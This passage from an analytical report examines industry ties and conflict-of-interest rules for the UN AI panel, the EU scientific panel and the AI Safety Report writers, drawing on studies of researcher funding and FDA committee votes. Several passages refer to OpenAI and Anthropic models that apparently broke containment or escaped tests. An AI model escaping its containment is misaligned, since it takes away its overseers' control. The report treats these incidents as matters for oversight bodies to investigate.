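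The Chair appoints the writers and can presumably deal with a conflict informally by moving one of them to another chapter. That may work well when a writer discloses a tie, but the UK government's 2024 procedures don't require writers to do so. The procedures also don't assign anyone to decide when the Chair should step aside.

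## The ties of the people who were appointed

At least six of the UN panel's 40 members work for companies that build AI, though such a job does not show that a person is biased. The EU panel's rules exclude people who work for these companies. The 2026 Safety Report had 33 writers, none of whom named such a company as their employer.

### Company employees on the UN panel

The biographies on the United Nations website give six members a current post at a company that builds AI.

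| Member | Company | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Joëlle Barral | Google DeepMind | Leads AI research and healthcare innovation |
| Maximilian Nickel | Meta | Research director, working on alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) and the governance of the most advanced AI |
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Microsoft | Leads the AI for Good Lab in Kenya |
| Silvio Savarese | Salesforce | Chief scientist, and a professor at Stanford |
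| Andrei Neznamov | Sberbank | Managing director of human-centric AI |
| Román Orús | Multiverse Computing | Co-founder and chief scientific officer, and a physics professor in Spain |

Four more members founded or run smaller firms. Tuka Alhanai is a founding partner of Ghamut, which sells AI services, and Awa Bousso Dramé is chief executive of CoastGIS. Vukosi Marivate co-founded Lelapa AI and Piotr Sankowski co-founded MIM Solutions, though their biographies don't mention whether they still own part of those firms. These four bring the total to ten people, a quarter of the panel, not counting Jian Wang, the founder of Alibaba Cloud. The names are more informative than the total, because a small services firm has a much smaller stake in the panel's findings than Google does.

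The total could also be too low. Lior Rokach's biography mentions "entrepreneurial impact" without naming a business, and those of Haitao Song and Carlos Coello Coello name no current employer. Leslie Teo is hard to classify because Teo's work leading SEA-LION, a language model from the public programme AI Singapore, creates an interest in promoting the model but no tie to a company.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears in the biographies. Two members are linked to them indirectly, through Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest investors, and Google, which has invested heavily in Anthropic. The panel's first thematic brief was about AI agents that OpenAI was testing, so Tadesse's employer, Microsoft, had a financial interest in the subject, although Tadesse's laboratory works on projects with governments and charities.

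Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, recalls that governments widely agreed on the need to protect the panel from large technology companies. Oweke questions whether they can, since four of the 40 experts (evidently Barral, Nickel, Tadesse and Savarese) have their main job at such companies in the United States. Oweke adds that some of the companies face accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. Employment puts more direct pressure on a member than a shareholding would, because a Meta employee who signs a finding that embarrasses Meta has to keep working there.

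The UN's general answer predates Oweke's article. In *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres said that all members serve in a personal capacity, "independent of any government, company, or institution". He later told the panel, in remarks the UN published, that conflict-of-interest safeguards underpinned this independence. But members who disclose their ties and serve in a personal capacity can still depend on their employers for promotion. According to an automatic UN transcript, when the co-chairs presented the panel's first report in July 2026, journalists asked them about the power of technology companies but not about the panel members who work for those companies.

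### What the employees could have changed

The summary of the UN panel's *Preliminary Report* gives AlphaFold, a system that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, as its first example of AI's benefits. Google DeepMind, where Barral works, built AlphaFold. Almost any scientist would have chosen the same example, though a suspicious reader might see favouritism. The United Nations credits the report to the panel as a whole, so a reader can't easily find out whether Barral had anything to do with the passage.

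Savarese is a similar case. Savarese specialises in AI agents, which can plan and act with little supervision. The report has a section on them, and Salesforce sells them. Keeping Savarese away from the subject would have left the panel short of practical knowledge, but having Savarese draft the section alone would have created a conflict of interest.

The way the panel reaches agreement limits what any one member can do. Maria Ressa, one of the co-chairs, told the July briefing that the findings were "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people from very different backgrounds had to accept them. An employee of an AI company would therefore find it hard to insert a flattering claim that the others doubted, but easier to get a damaging claim softened, since the most contested findings needed the most negotiation. Still, no member had a veto. The report presents a "broad consensus"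 and doesn't expect each member to endorse every point.

The text is also critical of the industry. It warns that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could undermine democratic accountability, and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. The members from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce either agreed with these warnings or didn't keep them out of the text.

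Evidence from companies may have influenced the report more than company employees did. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel criticises developers for assessing their own systems, but relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them for its claims about what AI can do. Replacing the four employees with professors wouldn't have changed that, because the professors would have had to read the same company publications.

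Tucker and colleagues also think that the report pays too much attention to the most advanced AI and to catastrophic risks, and too little to the harm that existing systems do. They observe that this matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members, whose integrity they don't doubt. They object that the panel didn't explain how it chose and ranked its topics, so readers can't tell whether a subject is prominent because it matters most or because of who was on the panel. A research career can shape a person's priorities as much as a salary can, and a declaration of interests would reveal very little of that influence.

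### The EU panel's academics and nonprofit researchers

The European Commission's web page lists the EU panel's members only by name and nationality. The affiliations that follow come from announcements by employers and research networks and from the Safety Report's list of contributors, not from the members' declarations. They cover only some members and leave out shares, grants and former jobs, so they aren't enough to count the members' ties.

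The largest group in these announcements comes from ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. ELLIS (2026) congratulated ten of its researchers, a sixth of the panel, on their appointment. All ten work at universities or research institutes, such as Oxford, Linköping and the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen. None gave an AI company as an affiliation, as one would expect under a rule against company employees, but these affiliations don't show who funds their laboratories.

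A second group of five has links to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. According to the University of Cambridge, three are current members of the centre, including the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and two are former members. One of the five, José Hernández-Orallo, is also among the ten from ELLIS. These colleagues may think in similar ways, and some may find it awkward to challenge one another in a meeting, but their links to the centre don't tie them to a company.

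Mantas Mazeika works for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit. CAIS (2026) describes its mission as making sure that safety research reaches the structures that govern AI, and says that the panel's work falls squarely within that mission. Mazeika's employer therefore has strong views about what the panel should achieve, although it does not sell a chatbot.

Mazeika also has a professional interest in WMDP, a benchmark Mazeika contributed to at CAIS. It measures how much a model could help someone do serious harm, for instance with biological weapons. The EU panel advises on benchmarks, and at its meeting in November 2026 it discussed its first work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. If the panel compares tests for these risks, Mazeika may have to judge one that Mazeika helped to build. Because the same work also gave Mazeika relevant expertise, the sensible course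 would be for Mazeika to explain the benchmark to the other members and let them rate it.

### Evaluators with access to the companies

Organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities depend on the companies that develop the models for access to them. In the autumn of 2026, two of these companies made new arrangements with testing organisations.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access much like that of its own staff. It compared these employees to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own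 findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The comparison with bank examiners flatters both METR and Anthropic, because a bank examiner works for the state and the bank has to let the examiner in, whereas METR is inside Anthropic at the company's invitation. Still, the arrangement gives outsiders a much better view of a company's systems than its press releases do, and an evaluator with a right to publish can do the company real damage.

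At least one member of the EU panel has a link to these organisations. The 2026 Safety Report lists Charlotte Stix, one of its writers, at Apollo Research. The European Commission requires panel members to update their declarations "whenever a change of circumstances requires it". If a member worked for Apollo and had completed the declaration truthfully before the appointments in June, would an agreement between Apollo and OpenAI five months later count as such a change?

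The agreement doesn't seem to fall under the declaration form's employment heading, because the member still has the same job at the same employer. It does seem to fall under research support, because an evaluator can't buy access to the inside of OpenAI elsewhere, although someone could argue that this access is a condition of the work and not support for it. Either way, an agreement with a company that the panel is helping to question belongs under the form's catch-all last heading on any fair reading.

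The member should therefore declare it. The case is stronger because both companies' announcements came after the panel's special meeting on 9 October and before 25 November, when the European Commission reported that members had contributed questions for the two companies. Members from METR or Apollo may have declared them promptly and contributed no questions, and nothing suggests that anyone behaved badly.

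A declared agreement may or may not create a conflict of interest, depending largely on how close the member is to the work and what subject the panel is considering. One of the six METR employees with access to Anthropic would have a far more direct tie than a colleague who studies something else. A member whose employer depends on OpenAI for access would be poorly placed to draft a question about an escaped OpenAI model, but could probably give sound advice on how to measure a model's computing power.

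Confidentiality creates a separate problem, even if no money changes hands. A panel member who works as an evaluator inside OpenAI might learn how a model broke out of a test and be bound not to reveal it. If the panel then discussed what to ask OpenAI about that incident, the member would have to pretend to know less, or steer colleagues towards the right question without saying why. It would be more honest for the member to leave the room during that discussion.

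Members can also have an interest in a particular testing method, independent of any one company. Evaluation organisations build their reputations on particular methods, and the panel advises the AI Office on which methods to use. A member from such an organisation might be the wrong person to have the final say on its method, even if they sincerely and correctly believe it is the best.

### The Safety Report's writers and its company reviewers

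The 2026 Safety Report (Bengio et al.) lists 33 writers. Of these, 14 gave a university as their affiliation, five a research institute or public body, such as Inria in France, and 12 a think tank, nonprofit or similar research organisation. The other two, including Stephen Clare, one of the two lead writers, appear as "Independent".

On this list, "Independent" seems to mean that the writer named no employer. The writer may still have ties, as a freelance researcher with several clients would. The list also leaves out past jobs. Geoffrey Hinton, a senior adviser, appears under the University of Toronto, although he worked for Google for about ten years, until 2023. His departure was front-page news, but a less famous adviser's former job would be much harder to find.

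The companies took part openly as reviewers. The 18 industry reviewers include the best-known American developers, as well as Naver and LG AI Research from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, the consultancy Deloitte, and Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan language-technology company. They saw a consolidated draft after outside specialists had commented on earlier drafts. The writers then took up comments "where appropriate", at their own discretion.

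A company could therefore point out that a sentence about its safety test was out of date, or offer a study that the writers had missed, but it couldn't delete the sentence. It had the most influence when it knew something that nobody else did. If a developer told the writers that a newer, unpublished test had given a better result, they couldn't check the claim and had to decide how far to trust the company. The report names the reviewers but doesn't include their comments, so a reader can't see which sentences changed after a company objected.

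Rivalry between the reviewers offers some protection. If Google DeepMind exaggerated the safety of its models, OpenAI and Anthropic would have the knowledge and the motive to object. All three companies would be less likely to correct a passage that made the whole industry look safer, or new regulation seem less necessary, because they would all gain from it.

Alongside the 18 companies, the report lists 30 reviewers under civil society. One of them is NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry, which would fit better under industry. Five others employ members of the writing team: the Alan Turing Institute, the Carnegie Endowment, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Centre for the Governance of AI and SaferAI. No industry reviewer employs a member of the team. The writing team thus had closer ties to civil society than to the companies, which is good for independence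 from industry but less good for getting tough criticism from civil society.

The least visible interests belong to about 70 "informal reviewers", whom the report thanks by name without giving their affiliations. They include James Manyika, who became a senior vice-president at Google in 2022. The writers presumably knew whose comments they were reading, but readers who don't recognise his name can't tell from the list where he works. The Secretariat listed employers for the writers and senior advisers, and could have done the same for the reviewers in a few lines.

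### People who serve on more than one body

Six people had a leading, writing or senior advisory role in the 2026 Safety Report and also sit on the EU or UN panel. Including the July 2025 list of the Expert Advisory Panel adds a seventh, Balaraman Ravindran.

| Person | Safety Report | EU panel | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair | Member | Co-chair |
| Maksym Andriushchenko | Chapter lead | Member | |
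| Charlotte Stix | Writer | Member | |
| Fredrik Heintz | Senior adviser | Member | |
| Teresa Ludermir | Senior adviser | | Member |
| Bernhard Schölkopf | Senior adviser | | Member |
| Balaraman Ravindran | Expert Advisory Panel | | Member |

Another six members of the EU panel were informal reviewers of the Safety Report: Markus Anderljung, Miles Brundage, Adam Gleave, José Hernández-Orallo, Marius Hobbhahn and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. They bring the total to 13. Ten of the EU panel's 60 members had some part in the Safety Report, and so did at least four of the UN panel's 40.

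Bengio is the only person on all three bodies. Bengio has far more control over the Safety Report than over the UN panel, where many others have to agree, or the EU panel, where Bengio has one vote in 60. Bengio is also the founder of Mila and co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that researches safer kinds of AI. If either organisation had a stake in a question before the three bodies, Bengio's tie to it would be relevant to all three.

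The three bodies share institutions as well as people. ELLIS counts four of its researchers on the UN panel, in addition to the ten on the EU panel. The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen alone has links to all three bodies, through Andriushchenko, Schölkopf and Sahar Abdelnabi, a member of the EU panel. Members of a large research network are only loosely tied and disagree about many things, but they attend the same conferences, review one another's papers, and are likely to find the same studies convincing.

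In February 2026 the Safety Report used the phrase "evidence dilemma" for the choice governments face between acting before they have good evidence and waiting until it may be too late. The UN panel's report used it in July for much the same problem, and Bengio and Ressa both repeated it at the briefing. The idea is sound, but the same person headed both reports, so its appearance in both is weak evidence that two groups of scientists arrived at it separately.

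If two reports each have a one in ten chance of getting a particular finding wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong one time in 100. But if half of each report's chance of error comes from a study that both rely on, both will be wrong about one time in 19, and their agreement is much weaker evidence that the finding is right. Mistakes can spread from one report to another through shared members, but shared sources are probably a more important route.

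Ressa told the July briefing that scientists from every region "looked at the same evidence and arrived at the same place". Most of the UN panel's members had no listed part in the Safety Report and could have rejected how Bengio and its other writers interpreted the evidence. Their agreement is therefore a check on that interpretation, but a much weaker check on the evidence itself, particularly when a company produced it and nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

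Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 Safety Report to risks from the most advanced systems, partly to complement the UN panel's work, and left out subjects such as bias and copyright that the 2025 edition had covered. The EU panel is the most likely of the three to provide an independent check on what the other two have published, because the AI Office can demand answers from companies instead of relying on what they choose to release. If OpenAI's reply about its escaped models contradicted the published accounts, the EU panel could be among the first to know, though confidentiality might prevent its members, including Bengio, from telling the other two bodies.

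## How many qualified experts have no industry ties

Most computer science professors at leading North American universities probably have an industry tie if any past link to a large technology company counts, but most AI researchers have none if only a current job at a company counts. People who find the panels' rules too strict and people who find them too lax can therefore both cite real figures. Hardly any of those figures describe the experts who test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, who are the hardest to replace.

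### The Grey Hoodie professors

In its 2024 letter to the Commission, ICCL cited a count of industry ties from *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which is now several years old. Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of 267 tenure-track computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for links to 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

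They found that 77 of the 267 professors had at some point received a grant or award directly from one of the companies and 72 had not. The other 118 had published too little about their funding to tell. The 77 made up 52% of the professors whose funding they could establish, and 29% of all the professors. When they also counted company money for a doctorate and any past job, internship or consultancy, the figures rose to 84% and 47%.

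The 84% is the share among professors whose history is known. It would apply to all the professors only if the other 119 resembled them, and they may not. If none of the 119 had a link, the share for all the professors would be 47%, and if all of them did, it would be 91%. For direct grants alone, the corresponding range is 29% to 73%.

Professors who had written about the ethics of AI had more ties than their colleagues. Abdalla and Abdalla could establish the history of 33 of them, and 32 had some link to the companies. A panel therefore can't assume that appointing ethicists instead of engineers will avoid the problem. Philosophers may have ties too. O'Connor and Callender (2026), in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, call ties between philosophers and companies that make AI products "especially common" and ask philosophy journals to require disclosure. O'Connor says these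 ties have grown in the last five years, according to UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026).

The Grey Hoodie figures come from four elite universities, where company money tends to concentrate, and none of them is in Europe. The figures also predate ChatGPT.

Most new AI researchers go into industry. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) repeats an older estimate that 70% of people with new AI doctorates go straight to a company. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* puts the share at 63% for the United States and Canada in 2024. Another 32%, or 145 people, went into academia.

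Academics also still write most AI research. Stanford HAI attributes 68% of AI publications in 2024 to academia and 11% to industry. But of the 95 notable models released in 2025, companies built 87 on their own and universities built one. A panel can therefore choose from a very large pool of people who understand AI research, but almost anyone who has helped to build a leading model did so at a company.

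### Counting papers and counting people

Most of the newer studies count papers and usually treat a paper as tied to industry if any of its authors is. This makes ties look more common than they are among individual researchers.

Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field behind chatbots. At least one author listed a company affiliation on 28% of the papers, and on more than a third of those from 2024. But only 3% of the papers were written entirely by company authors. The other papers with company authors also had authors from universities and other bodies, and whether those co-authors have industry ties depends on whether joint work counts as one.

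Formal joint appointments, in which a professor also works for a company, seem to be less common than joint papers. Bosten and Kleinberg cite an earlier study of 22 million articles from all the sciences, which found that fewer than 5% of authors with more than one affiliation listed both a university and a company. The figure could well be higher in AI, where companies are eager to hire professors and can let them keep their university jobs.

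In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) studied 295 papers by 1,210 authors from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had been funded by, worked with or been employed by Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. Only 21% of the authors had a tie recent enough for the journal's rules to require disclosure (three to five years), but 49% of the papers had at least one such author. Both figures can be true because a paper usually has several authors, and three drawn at random from this group would include at least one with a tie about half the time.

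Counts of company funding are much lower. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences and includes only funding that authors acknowledged. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded 10% of the papers. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2025) reports that academic and company researchers co-wrote 9% of papers at two of the same conferences.

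In both datasets the share peaked around 2020 or 2021 and then fell. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies may be publishing more through their own channels and less at conferences, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that researchers have become more independent.

| Study | Sample | What counts as a tie | Share with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamauchi and Katsurai | 20,549 AI conference papers, 2010–2023 | Authors from both academia and a company | 9% |
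| Gnewuch and Ruas | AI conference papers, 2018–2022 | Company funding that the paper acknowledges | 10% |
| Bosten and Kleinberg | 58,687 language-processing papers, 2000–2024 | At least one author at a company | 28% |
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | 1,210 authors of social media research | Funding, joint work or a job, found in public records | 21% |
| Abdalla and Abdalla | 267 computer science professors | A company grant or award at any time | 29% to 73% |
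| Abdalla and Abdalla | The same professors | Any financial link at any time | 47% to 91% |

The four definitions of an industry tie that matter most for the three panels are a current job, a current contract, a grant within five years and any past link. None of these studies applies all four to the same people. Abdalla and Abdalla come closest. Among the professors they studied, 77 had a tie under the grant definition, and counting any past link added 48 more.

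The largest gap is that no study in the table counts current contractors separately, so nobody can confidently say what share of experts the EU's bar excludes.

### Ties that public records miss

All these counts are probably too low, because researchers often leave ties out of their papers. Readers could see a link to industry in only 20% of the social media papers, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues searched and found links in 49%. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the journal's rules covered.

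The researchers then checked their method against the CVs of 80 academics who had edited papers for the journals. Only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor showed up in published acknowledgements or lists of awards. The AI Office checks applicants' declarations against publicly available information. If AI researchers' funding is equally hard to find, this check would miss most of what an applicant left out.

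*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examines an article that called for AI policy based on science and evidence. Five of the 17 authors had company affiliations that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and the others had co-founded AI or data companies.

Researchers may leave out a tie without meaning to hide it. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) found several papers whose authors named a company as a funder and still declared no competing interests. They suspect many researchers don't think of their industry ties as relevant. An applicant who thinks this way would probably leave the EU form's catch-all heading blank.

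### Are publicly funded academics enough?

ICCL told the Commission in 2024 that it would easily find an excellent and impartial panel, because the Commission and the member states already fund the best academics in their fields. If there were a shortage of impartial experts, which ICCL thought unlikely, it wanted the Commission to keep experts with conflicts off the panel and consider them for the Advisory Forum instead.

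A year later, Zenner argued that the best people in AI often have some contact with industry, such as a research grant, policy work or a contract for red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Zenner did not think this had to be a problem, as long as the panel had "a decent number" of experts without ties and was impartial as a group.

The two disagree less about supply than they seem to, since Zenner also assumed that the Commission could find a decent number of experts without ties. They disagree about whether a panel made up only of such experts would be good enough.

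Some evidence supports ICCL's position. Public bodies and nonprofits funded 51% of the conference papers that Gnewuch and Ruas studied, five times the share that companies funded. The Commission also filled the EU panel despite the panel's independence rule. None of the Safety Report's writers listed a leading AI developer as an employer.

But academics on public salaries can also receive company grants. In the Grey Hoodie data, 45% of professors with known funding at two public universities, Toronto and Berkeley, had received company money directly. At two private universities, MIT and Stanford, 58% had. That difference is too small to support ICCL's argument. ICCL was writing about European academics, and European universities may be different, but none of these studies measures industry ties there.

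ICCL's letter also includes a quotation that weakens its case. Jonathan Kanter, then the head of antitrust enforcement at the US Department of Justice, had said that in many fields it was becoming "increasingly rare" to meet a truly neutral academic expert. If that is true of AI, the Commission would have more trouble finding independent experts than ICCL promised.

The social media study gives the best support for Zenner because it found that ties were much more common among prominent researchers. Researchers with three or more papers in the leading journals were likely to have a tie, and those with six or more almost always had one. An official who wants to appoint the best-known researchers would therefore find ties much more often than the 21% average across all authors.

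Prominence is a poor measure of ability if companies help to create it. In their 2025 article, Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how a company can raise the standing of a few researchers by giving them money and exclusive data, because top journals prefer studies with large datasets. The evidence doesn't show whether ties lead to prominence or prominence attracts ties, and both probably happen. To the extent that ties lead to prominence, a panel that recruits the most prominent people is partly recruiting those whom companies chose to support, and overlooking equally capable people with shorter publication lists.

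### Learning to test models from the outside

Zenner wanted the EU panel to have skill in testing models from outside the leading companies. Researchers can learn much of this without a company's help by practising on models already on sale, or on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Stanford HAI, unrestricted open weights were the second most common form of release among the notable models of 2025.

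Academics have used these opportunities. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Six American universities produced 795, and five leading companies produced 383. Someone who has used an open model to learn how to design a fair test and tell a real ability from a lucky answer can apply most of those skills to an unreleased model.

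Other knowledge is much harder to get from outside the companies. Strauss and colleagues list information that only the companies hold, including records of how people use their models, reports of safety incidents and internal test results. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that universities lack comparable access to the data and computing power needed for the most advanced research.

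This matters for the EU panel's current work. The panel helped the AI Office question OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken containment on systems few outsiders have seen. A former employee would have a better idea of which logs exist and which answers are evasive. An academic could still ask good questions, but might not notice when the company had answered a slightly different one.

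Abdalla and Abdalla thought critical research was nearly impossible unless companies opened systems that they protect as trade secrets, so academics who wanted to do it had to expose themselves to conflicts of interest. They preferred a law that would force companies to give unaffiliated academics access. The EU has gone part of the way by letting the Commission appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Experts who gain experience this way don't depend on the company's goodwill to get it.

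Access on a company's terms can also mislead outsiders. In the Social Science One project, Meta took almost two years to deliver data it had promised to academics. They had produced several papers before anyone discovered that the dataset was missing nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Nothing suggests that Meta did this on purpose, but the academics had no independent way to check the data. The observer of a later Meta project, which let academics study the company's platforms during the 2020 US election, called the arrangement "independence by permission".

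Company access is therefore valuable mainly for learning how the companies work internally. Experts can learn testing methods elsewhere, and not every member of a 60-person panel needs inside knowledge.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The size of the pool also depends on who counts as qualified. Researchers produced about 258,000 AI publications in 2024, which suggests a large pool if any AI researcher qualifies. But *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of only about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, and another 500 on non-technical AI safety.

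Suppose that 1,000 people in the world are qualified to sit on a panel. (This number and the ones that follow are invented.) Removing everyone who works for an AI company leaves 700. Also removing those with a current company contract leaves 500, and removing those who have held a company grant in the past five years leaves 300. The EU panel has 60 seats, so even the strictest rule leaves five candidates for each seat, which does not look like a shortage.

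The average is misleading because panel members aren't interchangeable. An expert on copyright can't replace an expert on cyberattacks. Suppose a country has five specialists in testing models for one danger, and each has an 80% chance of an industry tie because they need company access more than most researchers do. If the ties are independent, there is about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that all five have one, in which case a strict rule would exclude every specialist.

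The next table repeats the calculation for each stage of the invented pool and for the specialists with heavier industry ties. The last column shows the results if each of the 27 EU countries had five specialists.

| Who has a disqualifying tie | Chance of a tie for each specialist | Chance that none of the five is free | Countries out of 27 with nobody free, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 30% | 0.2% | Fewer than 1 |
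| Employees and contractors | 50% | 3% | About 1 |
| Employees, contractors and recent grant holders | 70% | 17% | 4 or 5 |
| Specialists with more ties than average | 80% | 33% | About 9 |

In this example, a bar on employees and contractors, like the EU's, would make the panel only slightly harder to fill. Filling it becomes difficult when a rule also excludes grant holders, or when the specialists have more industry ties than other researchers. National quotas add to the difficulty, because a country with no eligible specialist can't give its place to one from a neighbouring country.

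Assuming that ties are independent also understates the chance that no specialist is free of them. If all five specialists work in the same laboratory and depend on the same funding, they either all have a tie or all have none, and the chance that nobody is free rises from 33% to 80%. The chance in real countries is probably between these figures, since specialists in a small field often share employers and funders.

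A panel that can recruit anywhere is much more likely to find someone without ties. If there were 50 of these specialists worldwide, each with the same 80% chance of a tie, an average of ten would have none. If their ties were independent, the chance that all 50 had ties would be about one in 70,000. But all three panels, national regulators and the companies themselves would want those ten people.

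## What similar rules achieved in other fields

Keeping experts with industry ties off a panel is worthwhile only if ties change advice and a rule can reduce them without losing too much expertise. The best evidence on both points comes from US drug committees. Their members vote in public on a named company's product, so researchers can compare the votes of people with and without ties. They have found mostly small differences. The research on disclosure is more of a problem for the UN panel, because disclosure is its only published safeguard.

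### Votes on US drug committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve a drug. The FDA makes the final decision, but from 2010 to 2021 it agreed with its advisers in most cases, according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*.

In 2005, one committee reviewed the risks of three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had received consulting fees from at least one of the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, while members without conflicts cast 56% of theirs for the drugs. Without the votes of those who had received fees, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

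Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, examined 221 FDA advisory committee meetings held between 2001 and 2004. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA for more disclosure. At 73% of the meetings, at least one committee member or voting consultant declared a conflict. Members and consultants recused themselves in only about 1% of all appearances.

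At 76 of these meetings, members voted yes or no on a particular drug. Excluding everyone with a conflict would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but would not have changed any result.

The 31 meetings are weaker evidence than they seem, because leaving out members with conflicts can shrink the margin even when they voted like everyone else. If a committee votes 12 to 0 for a drug and three of the 12 have conflicts, leaving them out makes the vote 9 to 0, which counts as a less favourable margin.

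A second comparison avoided this problem by excluding unanimous votes. Members with any conflict were 10% more likely than their colleagues to vote for the drug. But the difference came from members with ties to a competitor of the drug's maker, who were 20% more likely to support it. Members with ties to the maker showed no clear difference, though only 11 of the meetings compared included any.

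The FDA objected that someone who advises a competitor and votes for the drug is voting against their own financial interest, which would mean that the members with conflicts had behaved rather well. Lurie and colleagues had suggested another explanation, that any tie to industry may go with a generally favourable attitude towards it. The data fit both explanations. The second would be the bigger problem for an AI panel, because a member would bring that attitude to every question, and recusal from one company's business would not help.

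The FDA then paid a consultancy to repeat the work with more data. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) covered 172 meetings on drugs, medical devices and biological products, and found no evidence that members tended to vote for their own financial interests. Excluding members with conflicts would have changed the result at seven of the 139 meetings that included such members. Six of those changes involved a tied vote, and one turned a yes into a no. In non-unanimous votes, excluding members with links to the sponsor lowered the product's margin at 19 meetings and raised it at 18.

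### One company or several

Pham-Kanter (2014) used a much larger sample of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. This made it possible to distinguish members with ties only to the sponsor from those with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors.

On FDA advisory committees, members with ties only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting for it compared with members without ties. If a member without ties had a 50% chance of voting for the sponsor, a member with ties only to the sponsor would have about a 60% chance. Members who sat on an advisory board only for the sponsor had 4.97 times the odds, or about an 83% chance on the same assumption. Members with ties to both sides had 1.16 times the odds, a difference small enough to be chance. The Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014) adds that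 members who had received honoraria from both sides were less likely than members without ties to vote for the sponsor.

| Study | Members compared with those without the tie | Likelihood of voting for the product |
|---|---|---|
| Lurie and colleagues | Any conflict | 10% higher |
| Lurie and colleagues | Tie to the sponsor | No clear difference |
| Ackerley and colleagues | Any conflict | No clear difference |
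| Pham-Kanter | Ties to the sponsor alone | Odds 1.49 times as high |
| Pham-Kanter | Ties to the sponsor and competitors | No clear difference |

This doesn't prove that ties to several companies are harmless. Judging by the published p-values, the gap between 1.49 and 1.16 could easily be due to chance too. Companies also choose their advisers and may invite people who already admire their products, in which case a board seat reflects a favourable opinion rather than causing it.

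The distinction between ties to one company and ties to several competitors could still matter a great deal for AI, where rival companies may fund the same researcher. A professor whose only outside funder is OpenAI could lose that funding by voting for an alert about an OpenAI model. If the professor also has grants from Google and Meta, only one of the three grants is at risk, and the other two funders might welcome an alert about a competitor, so the ties partly cancel out when the question is about a single company.

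Grants from several companies add up when the companies all want the same answer. Every leading developer would save money if the EU set lighter duties for the most powerful models, so on that question three grants create a larger conflict of interest than one. AI companies also own parts of each other. Google has a large investment in Anthropic, for example, so a researcher with grants from both has funders that are not fully independent of each other.

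Turning the finding directly into a rule would be a mistake, because an expert disqualified by one grant could then become eligible by accepting two more.

How researchers define a conflict of interest can reverse their results. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that members who had conflicts under the FDA's narrow definition were slightly more likely to vote for approval, while those who had conflicts under a broader definition were less likely to. Members' characteristics, such as their level of expertise, predicted votes better than their finances did.

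All of these studies are also limited because they include only people whom the FDA allowed to vote. Lurie (2024) points out in *Testimony of Peter Lurie, MD, MPH* that the FDA has recused more advisers for conflicts than it has allowed to serve with waivers, and that the recused advisers may have had more serious conflicts. Critics who look only at the waivers overlook the advisers whom the FDA excluded. For the same reason, a small effect among the people who voted can't show that the FDA could safely have admitted everyone.

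### When disclosure makes advice worse

If ties can bias advice, the easiest remedy is to disclose them. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure with jars of coins. One person estimated how much money was in a jar, with advice from another who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. In one version they disclosed this, and in another they did not.

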